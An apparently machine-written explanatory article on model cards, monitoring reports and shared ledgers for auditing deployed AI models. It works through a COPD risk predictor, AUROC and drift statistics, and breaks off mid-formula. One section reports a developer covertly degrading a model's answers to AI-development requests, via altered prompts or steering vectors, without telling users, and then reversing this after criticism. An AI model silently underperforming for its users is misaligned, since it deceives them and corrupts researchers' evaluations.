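# Model cards, monitoring reports and shared ledgers for auditing deployed AI models

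## What model cards, monitoring reports and shared ledgers are

A model card describes what an AI model is for, how its developer built and tested it, and what its known limits are. A monitoring report describes how the model performed over a stated period after release, which incidents occurred and how its inputs changed. A shared ledger is a record that several parties can read and check, and that no single party can alter unnoticed. Organisations would combine them by entering their cards, their reports and the approvals of both in the ledger, so that an outsider could reconstruct a model's history without relying on the operator's own database.

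The need for these records usually becomes clear after something has gone wrong. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that organisations often cannot then reconstruct which version of a model was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release. This information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads, if anyone kept it.

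For example, Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026) published a model card in *SMART* for a model that estimates the risk of a moderate or severe flare-up within twelve months in hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with confirmed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The values on the card are illustrative, and the model is not in clinical use.

### The documents and the means of checking them

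A *deployed model* is a trained model that people inside or outside an organisation use, such as a bank's chat assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages. Its *model card* is a document with a fixed set of headings. For example, the COPD predictor's card gives decision support as the model's purpose and lists diagnosing COPD among its unintended uses.

AI laboratories publish a longer document, the *system card*, which covers a released model and the safeguards around it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model itself resists prompts designed to get around its refusals and describes the monitoring OpenAI runs on top of it.

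A *monitoring report* is a dated account of a deployed model's performance over a stated period. The COPD card contains only a plan for such reports. The plan is to check two things every quarter: calibration (whether the predicted risks match how often flare-ups happen) and the AUROC in each subgroup of patients. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have a flare-up than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC below 0.72 would trigger a new validation. A report for January to March would give the figures for those months, so readers could see whether anyone had carried out the plan.

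Both kinds of document need to name a *model version*, a fixed configuration distinguishable from earlier and later ones. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are not enough to identify the version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A log that recorded only the weights would not show which product a user had used.

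Two tools from cryptography link a document to a record. A *content hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The hash of the first version of the COPD card begins with 43a94e0c. If someone downloads the card and computes a different hash, the file differs from the one its developer registered. The hash is the same length however long the document is, so a ledger can hold the hash while the document is stored elsewhere.

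A *digital signature* is a code showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. According to the *digital signature* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a properly implemented signature lets others verify where the file came from, that nobody has changed it since, and that the signer cannot later disown it. If a hospital's reviewer signs the COPD card, anyone with the matching public key can make those checks, but they don't show whether the reviewer read the card carefully.

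The *shared ledger* records each filed card, filed report, approval and withdrawal as an *entry*. For the COPD predictor, the ledger shows that a developer's account filed version 1.0.0, that other accounts approved, published and later withdrew it, and that version 2.0.0 replaced it. Lohachab and colleagues keep this ledger on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers that agree on each new entry by a fixed procedure. Other designs don't use a blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording how the public takes part in AI governance, allows a single organisation to keep a signed log and periodically deposit a fingerprint of it with an outside service. Without that deposit, one party would still hold everything, and the log would not be shared in any useful sense.

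### The parties and their reasons for distrust

The *developer* builds the model and normally writes its card. A *reviewer* examines the card and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. The *deploying organisation*, such as a hospital or bank, uses the model and sees how it behaves in use. A *regulator* sets rules and can enforce them. An *outside auditor* belongs to neither the developer nor the deploying organisation, and checks the record and the claims in it. The *operator* runs the computers that hold the records, and is usually the developer or the deploying organisation. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models, deploy them and write the system cards.

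Everyone else has a reason to doubt the developer, who profits if the model looks good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict at the companies that build the most capable models, where the firm that competes on speed and market position also decides whether its own system is too risky to release. Internal safety teams can be pressured to narrow a review or sign off early, so their approval is partly subject to the same conflict. The developer of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial predictor of sepsis in hospital patients, reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an independent validation cited by Lohachab and colleagues found 0.63. The developer need not have lied, since a model can do worse on one hospital's patients than on another's, but a hospital that relied on the developer's figures would have expected a much better model.

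Deploying organisations have their own interests, as an invented case from Ojewale and colleagues illustrates. A vendor trains a language model to draft visit notes and follow-up plans for doctors. A hospital committee reads the evaluation reports and approves a limited rollout in adult primary care, on the understanding that doctors will check every draft. Some months later, the hospital's patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal test results, many from visits where the doctor had used the assistant. The vendor would prefer to find that doctors had not checked the drafts, while the hospital would prefer to find that a vendor update had made the drafts worse. To decide between these explanations, the safety office needs to know which version was active at each visit, which settings it ran with and who approved the expansion beyond the first users. The vendor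 and the hospital each hold some of this evidence.

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) objected that governments had to rely on whatever information developers volunteered. They proposed a national registry, a central government-controlled database in which developers would have to enter their most capable models before deployment. The government would hold the record, but developers would still supply the information and confirm or update it twice a year.

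Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this material is legitimately confidential, so they want auditors to have deep access under secure conditions. They doubt that publication alone can ever justify trust in such systems. Because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, they also ask for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. They warn that even an honest audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour change. An auditor's finding is therefore of little use to a later reader unless it states the version audited and the date.

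### What an operator can rewrite

Companies revise published documents, often for good reasons. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because a misconfiguration had affected the earlier evaluations. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later it rewrote the description of one group of safeguards because it had changed the safeguards, and on 25 June it corrected the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Both companies list these changes at the front of the document, which is good practice. But unless somebody kept the older file, readers have to rely on the company's own list to know what changed.

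An operator with something to hide can alter its own records. Suppose a hospital's card for a risk predictor carried no warning about patients without a confirmed diagnosis, and such a patient came to harm in June. The card is in a web application, the approvals are in a database and a log records every edit, but the same administrators control all three. One of them adds the warning to the card, changes the date in the database to March and deletes the log line that recorded the edit. Lohachab and colleagues note that a single database command, DELETE FROM audit_log, can erase an entire audit trail. An auditor who compares the three sources in July finds that they agree, but because one person altered all three, their agreement doesn't show that the warning was there before the patient was harmed.

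Better record-keeping on the operator's own machines does not solve this problem. *BioFirewall*, a proposed biosecurity screen for AI agents that design genomes, uses a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so an edit in the middle breaks every later link. *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges that an administrator who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the fingerprints. The administrator can also cut entries off the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. To detect either change, someone outside the administrator's control must already hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. The released software includes a connection for sending the fingerprint to a second party, but the project does not run a store to receive it.

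A shared ledger is useful because its copies and fingerprints are stored where the organization being audited can't change them. If the hospital had entered its model card in one in March, the auditor could have compared the July file with a fingerprint that the hospital's administrators could not change.

### How the idea developed, 2010 to 2026

The earliest version of the idea came from FICO, the American firm behind the credit score of that name, which was trying to keep track of its own models. FICO's *How to Use Blockchain to Build Responsible AI* gives the history. In much of the banking industry, when a data scientist who had built a model left, the employer would delete that person's directories. Nobody could then say for certain how the model worked or what data it was based on. From 2010, FICO's data science group wrote an "analytic tracking document" for each model, which recorded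 the design, the data, the success criteria and the scientists responsible.

On 11 September 2018 FICO applied for a patent on keeping these documents in a blockchain. The published application, *Blockchain for Data and Model Governance* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2020), defines a "shared ledger" as a decentralised database that each computer in a large network holds and updates independently. (The definitions above also include a log that one party runs and others can check.) Zoldi and Rahman considered a public system such as Bitcoin wasteful for this purpose and chose a network that admits only known participants, including developers, managers, validators and regulators, whose approvals the ledger would record. The patent office granted the patent in February 2023. The scheme is mainly a way for a company to enforce its own standard on its own staff, though FICO also mentions audits by outside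 parties as a use.

A model card is a record of one or two pages that gives a model's intended uses, its test data and its performance broken down by group, for instance by age, by sex and by the two combined. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model should come with one. Systematic errors in commercial systems had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. Joy Buolamwini, for example, had found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The card was meant for people affected by a model as well as for engineers and policymakers. It would also state the model version, so that readers could tell which version had a known bug. The proposal covered what to disclose but offered no protection against later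 edits to the card.

*A Blockchain-Based Approach for Model Card Accountability and Regulatory Compliance* (Lohachab and Urovi, 2024) combined the two lines of work. It uses smart contracts to control a model card from creation to withdrawal. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and accept a new entry only if it meets set conditions, for example that it comes from an account with the right role. The same group's SMART framework, which followed in August 2026, adds a detailed template for clinical models and a trial on a public test network, where an outsider can read the history of a card such as the COPD predictor's without going through the operator's servers.

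Someone who opens the COPD predictor's ledger can see which model card was filed, when, and which accounts approved it. Lohachab and colleagues do not present the framework as a way to certify that a model is safe or clinically useful. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, ensures that any change to a recorded event can be detected, but it explicitly does not address whether every event is recorded.

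## What a model card claims and how reliable published cards are

A model card contains many separate claims, and some can be true while others are false. The developer of the COPD predictor could describe its training data accurately and still overstate how well the model works. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in a system card as a statement that a system has or lacks a capability, or that its developer has mitigated a threat. Cards also contain statements about purpose, patients and data. A reader can ask what evidence would show each statement to be false.

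### The claims on the COPD card

The values on the COPD card are illustrative, but the card has the structure of a real one. These are its main statements:

| Subject | Statement on the card | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model supports clinicians' decisions by estimating the risk of a flare-up within twelve months | The developer sells it as a diagnostic test, or the software changes treatment without a clinician |
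| Intended patients | Hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with confirmed COPD and at least 12 months of records | The developer built or tested the model mainly on other patients |
| Exclusions | Not for children, for people without a confirmed diagnosis, or for telling COPD from asthma | The developer's own instructions recommend one of these uses |
| Data | Health records from one network, 2018 to 2023, with a sample size of 12,438 | The same search of the same database returns a different number |
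| Performance | AUROC of 0.78 on data held out from training | Someone reruns the model on the same data and gets a clearly different figure |
| Limits | Training data from a single network, no external validation, possible drift when care changes | The developer knew of a serious failure and left it out |

Some of these statements are easier to check than others. The card defines the intended patients with a code (concept 255573) from OMOP, a shared format for health records. Another hospital that uses OMOP can apply the same definition to its own records and count the patients who match, which it could not do with a free-text description such as "patients with lung disease".

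An exclusion restricts how people may use the model. If the card excludes children and a hospital runs the predictor on a child, the hospital has misused it, but the card is still accurate. The list of limits is the hardest part to check because the most likely fault is an omission. A hospital can test every limit on the list, but it needs outside evidence, such as an incident at another hospital, to discover a missing one.

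### Datasheets, bills of materials and safety cases

Three other documents overlap with the model card. A *datasheet* describes a dataset. For the COPD predictor, it would explain how the hospital network collected the records and which patients are missing from them. Developers can train many models on one dataset, so it makes sense to describe the data once, in a separate document.

A *bill of materials* is a parts list that would name the predictor's model file, its training data and every software library it uses, with version numbers. If someone found a security flaw in one of those libraries, the hospital could use the list to check whether it was affected. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers link this list to the model card. They also argue that the card alone doesn't tell an adopter enough, because much of the risk comes from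 the system around the model.

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The COPD card gives an AUROC of 0.78 and warns that clinicians may rely on the model too much. It contains no argument that 0.78 is good enough for deciding, say, which patients a clinic sees first. A safety case would need to state how many missed flare-ups are tolerable and why clinicians will catch the rest.

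Khuu and colleagues tried to rebuild safety-case arguments from the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published in August 2025. They drew diagrams linking each conclusion to a strategy and supporting evidence. For the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair, the strategy was to measure bias, and the evidence was the score on a single benchmark, BBQ. The card did not define fairness. This would be a very weak safety case, although the BBQ score may be correct.

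### Claimed and validated performance

The AUROC is based on every possible pair of one patient who had a flare-up and one who did not. It is the share of those pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the flare-up, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients had flare-ups, with predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three did not, with predicted risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and misranks only the patients at 30% and 50%, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The COPD card's 0.78 means that the model would rank 78 of 100 such pairs correctly.

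The AUROC depends only on the ranking. If the developer divided every predicted risk by ten, the AUROC would stay at 0.78, but a patient with a real risk of 40% would appear to have a risk of 4%. So the card also gives an expected calibration error of 0.03, which means that predicted and observed rates differ by about three percentage points on average across groups of patients with similar predictions.

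Two more figures on the card are harder to interpret because they depend on how common flare-ups are. The Brier score, 0.14, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a flare-up, 0 for none), so lower is better. The AUPRC, 0.42, summarises how well the model finds flare-ups without raising too many false alarms. If 20% of patients had a flare-up, a useless model that gave everybody a risk of 20% would have a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and an AUPRC of about 0.20, so the card's figures would both be improvements. If only 10% had one, giving everybody a risk of 10% would produce a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the card's 0.14.

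All four figures carry the status "claimed". The field for validated metrics is still pending and holds only placeholders. The developer tested the model on patients kept out of training, a safeguard against a model that has only memorised its training data. But those patients came from the same network as the training patients, so the test could not measure how the model would perform at a hospital with different patients or record-keeping.

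A model can perform much worse in independent testing than its developer reported. In the independent validation that Lohachab and colleagues cite, the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model's margin over guessing was at most half what the developer's figures implied.

Separate fields for the AUROC measured by the developer and the AUROC measured by an outsider would keep both figures on the card and show the gap between them. If a card had only one field, a hospital that saw 0.83 could not tell which of them had measured it. If the developer later replaced 0.83 with 0.63, readers would lose the evidence that the first figure had been too optimistic. Each figure also needs the name of whoever measured it, the patients, the date and the model version. In Lohachab and colleagues' own comparison, the card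 formats from Google, Hugging Face and IBM have no structured fields that separate developers' results from outsiders' results.

However, Lohachab and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently attests the individual numbers in their validated field, so a developer could enter its own. Their framework also calls a card "validated" once a reviewer has approved it. The COPD card was given this status while its validated metrics were still pending. A hospital that saw only the word "validated" in the card's history could easily conclude that someone had tested the model.

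### How complete published cards are

Researchers have mostly studied whether cards are complete, which is much easier to measure than whether they are accurate. A large early study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often neglected the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. By mid-2025 the site held more than 1.7 million models. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say more than half have incomplete documentation, but give no source.

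The best evidence on the largest developers is an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes a change log for its model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

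The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made several others stricter and kept only 9 unchanged, and the set of companies also changed. Better evidence of a decline in openness comes from companies that stopped disclosing something they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it withheld both.

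The scores also depend on how much effort a company makes. After the companies saw their draft scores and responded, the average rose by 9.71 points. This may partly explain why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher.

No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, so without this disclosure, readers can't tell how much of a published score to discount.

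System cards are much longer than the original model cards, but they cover some topics in far more depth than others. In the GPT-5 card, Khuu and colleagues found 74 claims, which they traced to 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet. Of these claims, 29 concerned the risk that the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, while fairness and support for multiple languages had one each. On users' emotional dependence on the model, the card gave only an intention to do more research, with no evidence of a result. Two annotators extracted the claims and settled disagreements with a third expert, so another team might count somewhat differently. Khuu and colleagues studied only one card in this detail.

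A model card that covers biological weapons in more detail than bias may reflect sensible priorities, since a weapon could do far more harm than a biased answer. But a bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions hardly faces the weapons risk, and it would learn little from such a card about whether the model treats its customers equally.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined how developers and others publicly report test results, on cards or elsewhere. It compared the reporting on 635 benchmarks with a list of details that a full report would include. For the median benchmark, 10.7% of those details were available. The temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9% of the records, and the maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, every record lacked the evaluation plan and its limits. The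 collection contains too many English-language tests and very large models to represent the whole field, and the 10.7% figure depends on how many details the researchers chose to list. Even so, temperature and maximum answer length are basic settings, and an outsider who reran a test without knowing them and got a lower score could not tell whether the original claim was false or the settings were different.

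### Edits after publication

Developers often change a card after publishing it, and a dated note is the clearest way to do this. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and, according to a note on the card's web page, added information about safeguards the next day.

The list of changes at the front of Anthropic's Fable 5 card mixes trivial edits with important ones. The entries for 11 June include a trivial spelling change, from "behaviour" to "behavior", and the replacement of a safeguard's description. An edit is substantive if it changes what evidence would show a claim to be false. The one-word correction to the result on Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated business, is substantive by this standard. The first version of the card stated that Fable 5 did best at "max effort" when the correct setting was "high effort", so anyone who tried to reproduce the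 result from that version would have used the wrong setting.

Copies saved by outsiders let readers check a developer's account of its edits. For example, Anthropic explained that its 25 June correction of the alignment risk brought the card's summary into line with the body. A text copy that an outsider posted on GitHub includes the 11 June changes but not the 25 June correction. In that copy, the risk is described as "low" in the summary but already as "very low" in a later section. This supports Anthropic's explanation, provided that the outsider copied the card faithfully.

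Some organisations do this systematically. ConductAtlas (2026) archives companies' policy documents, records the time and content hash of each capture, and publishes a comparison whenever the text changes. On 4 September 2026 it detected a change to the web page for the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI had not announced the change, and the only update note on the page was still the one from April. The new hash showed only that something had changed, but the comparison showed what was different. The opening line no longer repeated the card's title, and a newer article had replaced the oldest one in the list of suggested articles at the bottom, both small changes.

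ConductAtlas's written summary of this change was partly wrong. It said OpenAI had removed a link to an article about a security incident involving Hugging Face, which would suggest concealment, but the link is still in the new text. ConductAtlas's *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI did remove the link from the GPT-5 page three days later, and rates that change as low in severity because the safety claims stayed the same. In both cases, a reader needs to see the old and new text compared to judge whether the edit matters.

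The GPT-5.5 page that ConductAtlas captured is a short announcement that links to the card, which is a separate file. OpenAI could revise that file without changing the page or its hash, so the archive could miss the revision.

Watchtower, run by an advocacy group called the Midas Project, looks for changes to companies' safety policies and for conduct that breaks them. Gallagher describes one of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google published a card for a new model,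 Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, the older card accurately described a model that Deep Think's users no longer had. Comparing versions of that card would not have revealed the problem, because the card didn't need editing.

### The Fable 5 disclosure

A few sentences in a system card led Anthropic to change Fable 5 in June 2026. The 319-page card, released with the model on 9 June, disclosed that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less useful for requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, such as help with building the systems that train them. Users would not be told when this safeguard was triggered, whereas the cybersecurity and biology safeguards displayed a notice that a less powerful model was answering. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card, preserves the original wording.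 Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer, for example by altering the user's prompt or by using steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's launch blog post did not mention this safeguard. Readers found it in the card within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported protests from people who seldom agree. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the safeguard strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic had estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

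Some critics feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A researcher whose test triggered the safeguard would have unknowingly measured a weakened model, and could have published a score that was too low.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so such a safeguard has to be robust and takes longer to build. An invisible one could target fewer requests and let the company release the model sooner, but Anthropic now considered this the wrong choice. Users would see when a flagged request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers who used the model through their own software would receive a reason for each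 refusal. The restriction stayed, and Anthropic warned that the new version might block more harmless requests.

On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the card to match. The change log records that the safeguard had been different, and a later section still discusses the first version, but the introduction no longer includes the original description. Readers who want the exact words have to rely on copies made before the rewrite, such as the long excerpt Willison posted.

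Users could hardly have discovered the safeguard from the model's answers alone, so the card made a difference here. But outsiders could object only because Anthropic chose to disclose the safeguard.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats certain medical software as high-risk. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation includes the system's purpose, version and known limits, and how the provider developed and tested it. It contains much of the same information as a model card, but the provider has to show it to the authorities and need not publish it. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in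 "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Article 53 separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to comply. Companies that sign it agree to fill in a standard documentation form, update it when the model changes, and keep earlier versions for ten years. For the most capable models, they also send the AI Office a report on safety and security. An official investigating an edit could therefore ask for the earlier version of a form, but a hospital or a journalist would have no such right under the code.

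California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring a system card. The developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. In it, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

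SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher objects that the law lets companies write these frameworks and verify their own compliance, and that its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter them. She gives the example of Anthropic, which published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. Ball has defended the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards now.

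The legal texts also call for more than a static description. Lohachab and colleagues used text-matching rules and two language models to extract obligations and recommendations from the AI Act, the EU's medical device regulation, three US Food and Drug Administration documents and a reporting guideline. Of the 72 provisions within their framework's scope, 21 concerned what happens after a card is written, such as notices of changes, corrective action and monitoring after release. In a test against human-checked answers, 30% to 38% of the items the language models extracted were wrong, so the exact count is uncertain. The researchers do not offer the count as a legal interpretation.

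## What a monitoring report claims and how much it can detect

The performance figures on a model card come from tests the developer ran before release. The central claim of a monitoring report is that a particular version of the model performed at a stated level when used on a particular group of people between two dates. For example, a report on the COPD predictor might claim that version 1.0.0 had an AUROC of 0.76 among one hospital's outpatients in a given quarter.

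### What the plan must fix in advance

A developer that chooses its measures after seeing the data can choose flattering ones. After a bad quarter, it could report the average for the half-year, leave out the clinic with the worst results, or give the AUROC when the problem was calibration. A monitoring plan makes this harder if it sets the dates, the model version, the population, the measures, the threshold for each measure, and who has to act when a result crosses its threshold, all before the period starts.

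The COPD card's plan settles some of these. It includes a quarterly review and calls for a new validation if AUROC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%. As Lohachab and colleagues describe it, the plan doesn't specify who must start that validation, and it has no threshold for calibration. If the predicted risks all became far too low, the quarterly review would reveal it, but the plan wouldn't require anyone to fix it.

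*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging a model on several measures, ideally with acceptance thresholds set beforehand. Its example is a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. The card also defines the operating conditions in which the model should work well, so that staff can tell when the plant has moved outside them.

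A plan can also specify what happens after a limit is exceeded. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that six hospitals have installed to run AI models on medical images. If the gap in a model's performance between groups of patients exceeds its limit, the hospital revalidates the model in "silent mode", where it produces results that clinicians don't see. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the hospital goes back to an earlier version.

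### Logs, incident reports and new evaluations

A monitoring report summarises many uses of a model, whereas a raw log records each one. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for such logs. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The software creates the record when the model starts, so the log includes failed runs. Staff can add the outcome months later.

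Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four deployments. The largest, a model in New York that predicts which patients will miss appointments, produced 2.9 million records on 791,319 patients in eight months. Nobody could read all of these, and a hospital could not publish them without exposing its patients, but a report can give the totals.

But the log can also reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the report. At a hospital in Bern, MedLog recorded the predictions of BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor could have thought a patient was improving when the model was only working from old data. The original developers had looked for this effect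 and found it minor, but their test excluded the moments when measurements were missing. A quarterly AUROC would not have shown the cause.

An *incident report* describes one event, such as a patient harmed after a wrong prediction, and offers an explanation. A *new evaluation* tests the model against a trusted standard. For instance, one of the PACS-AI models uses X-ray video to estimate how well the heart pumps. Researchers compared its estimates for 207 patients with ultrasound scans taken within seven days, and found an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting reduced pumping. Such a good reference is seldom available for every patient in routine monitoring.

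Monitoring shows how often the model produces a result. In about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 PACS-AI jobs failed because the imaging study lacked the type of images the model needed. An accuracy figure based on completed jobs would leave out this 15%, so the report needs to give the failures separately.

### Input drift

*Input drift* is a change in the data that goes into the model. The hospital can measure it immediately, without waiting to see which patients have flare-ups. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category at two times:

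PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here p is a category's share in the reference data, q is its share in the new data, and Σ means adding over all categories. Suppose one of the COPD predictor's inputs is the number of flare-ups in the previous year. In the training data, 50% of patients had none, 30% had one and 20% had two or more. In the new quarter, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The first category contributes 0.10 × ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.022, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes −0.10 × ln(0.20/0.30) = 0.041. These add up to a PSI of 0.063.

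By a widely used rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means significant change that requires action. The PSI of 0.063 would count as little change, even though the share of patients with repeated flare-ups has risen by half.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, argues that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of patients and categories. Ba builds on a 2021 result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. If nothing has changed and the samples are large, the PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the two sample sizes, follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. For three categories, this product exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time.

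With 100 patients in each sample, the product is 50 × 0.063 = 3.1, so the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it is 31, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The rule of thumb gives the same result in both cases. It also gives false alarms in small samples. With 50 patients in each, chance alone would produce a PSI above 0.10 in about 29% of comparisons.

The COPD predictor has 12 inputs, and testing each one adds to the false alarms. If a hospital tested each input at the 5% level and the inputs were independent, it would get at least one false alarm in 46% of quarters in which nothing had changed. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs.

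The PSI also can't be calculated if a category is empty in one of the samples, since the logarithm is then undefined. Ba suggests using a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when some categories are small. For numeric inputs such as age, Windmann and colleagues suggest measures that don't require dividing the values into categories, such as the Wasserstein distance.

None of these measures shows whether the model has become worse. For example, an increase in patients with repeated flare-ups might not affect the performance of a model that handles such patients well.

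### Calibration, subgroups and incident counts

*Calibration drift* means that the predicted risks no longer match how often the event happens. The New York appointments model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the records, so this error hardly affected the overall figures. The mix of patients also differed, with 42% of evening appointments being for women's health, compared with 6% at other times.

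The example is a good reason to report results by subgroup, but small subgroups produce unreliable figures. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a plan for comparing how well AI models assess risks, needs about 500 interactions for its main comparison. Dividing them among 27 subgroups would leave about 18 in each, so the plan treats the subgroup results as exploratory.

In Bern, BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. Noori and colleagues also tracked this gap over successive 18-day periods. In one period the gap reached 0.31, and a running total of the deviations briefly crossed its warning threshold. The total then fell, so they think the likely cause was the small number of patients in each period. The study included only 64 women.

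An *incident count* is hard to interpret without the number of predictions, since two incidents in 600 predictions is a rate 100 times higher than two in 60,000. If a hospital makes 600 independent predictions and none leads to an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or one in 200, at the usual 95% confidence level. That assumes staff notice and report every incident, but some are never reported. A rising count may only mean that staff have become better at reporting.

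### Testing the COPD card's rule

Suppose the quarterly review covers 600 patients, 60 of whom had a flare-up, and the AUROC is 0.72, compared with the 0.78 claimed on the model card. To judge whether the model has become worse, the reviewers need to know how much the AUROC could vary by chance.

A formula by the statisticians Hanley and McNeil gives an approximate answer. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, used it to check in advance whether 193 patients would be enough. With A for the AUROC, n₁ for the number of patients with the event and n₀ for the number without it, the formula is:

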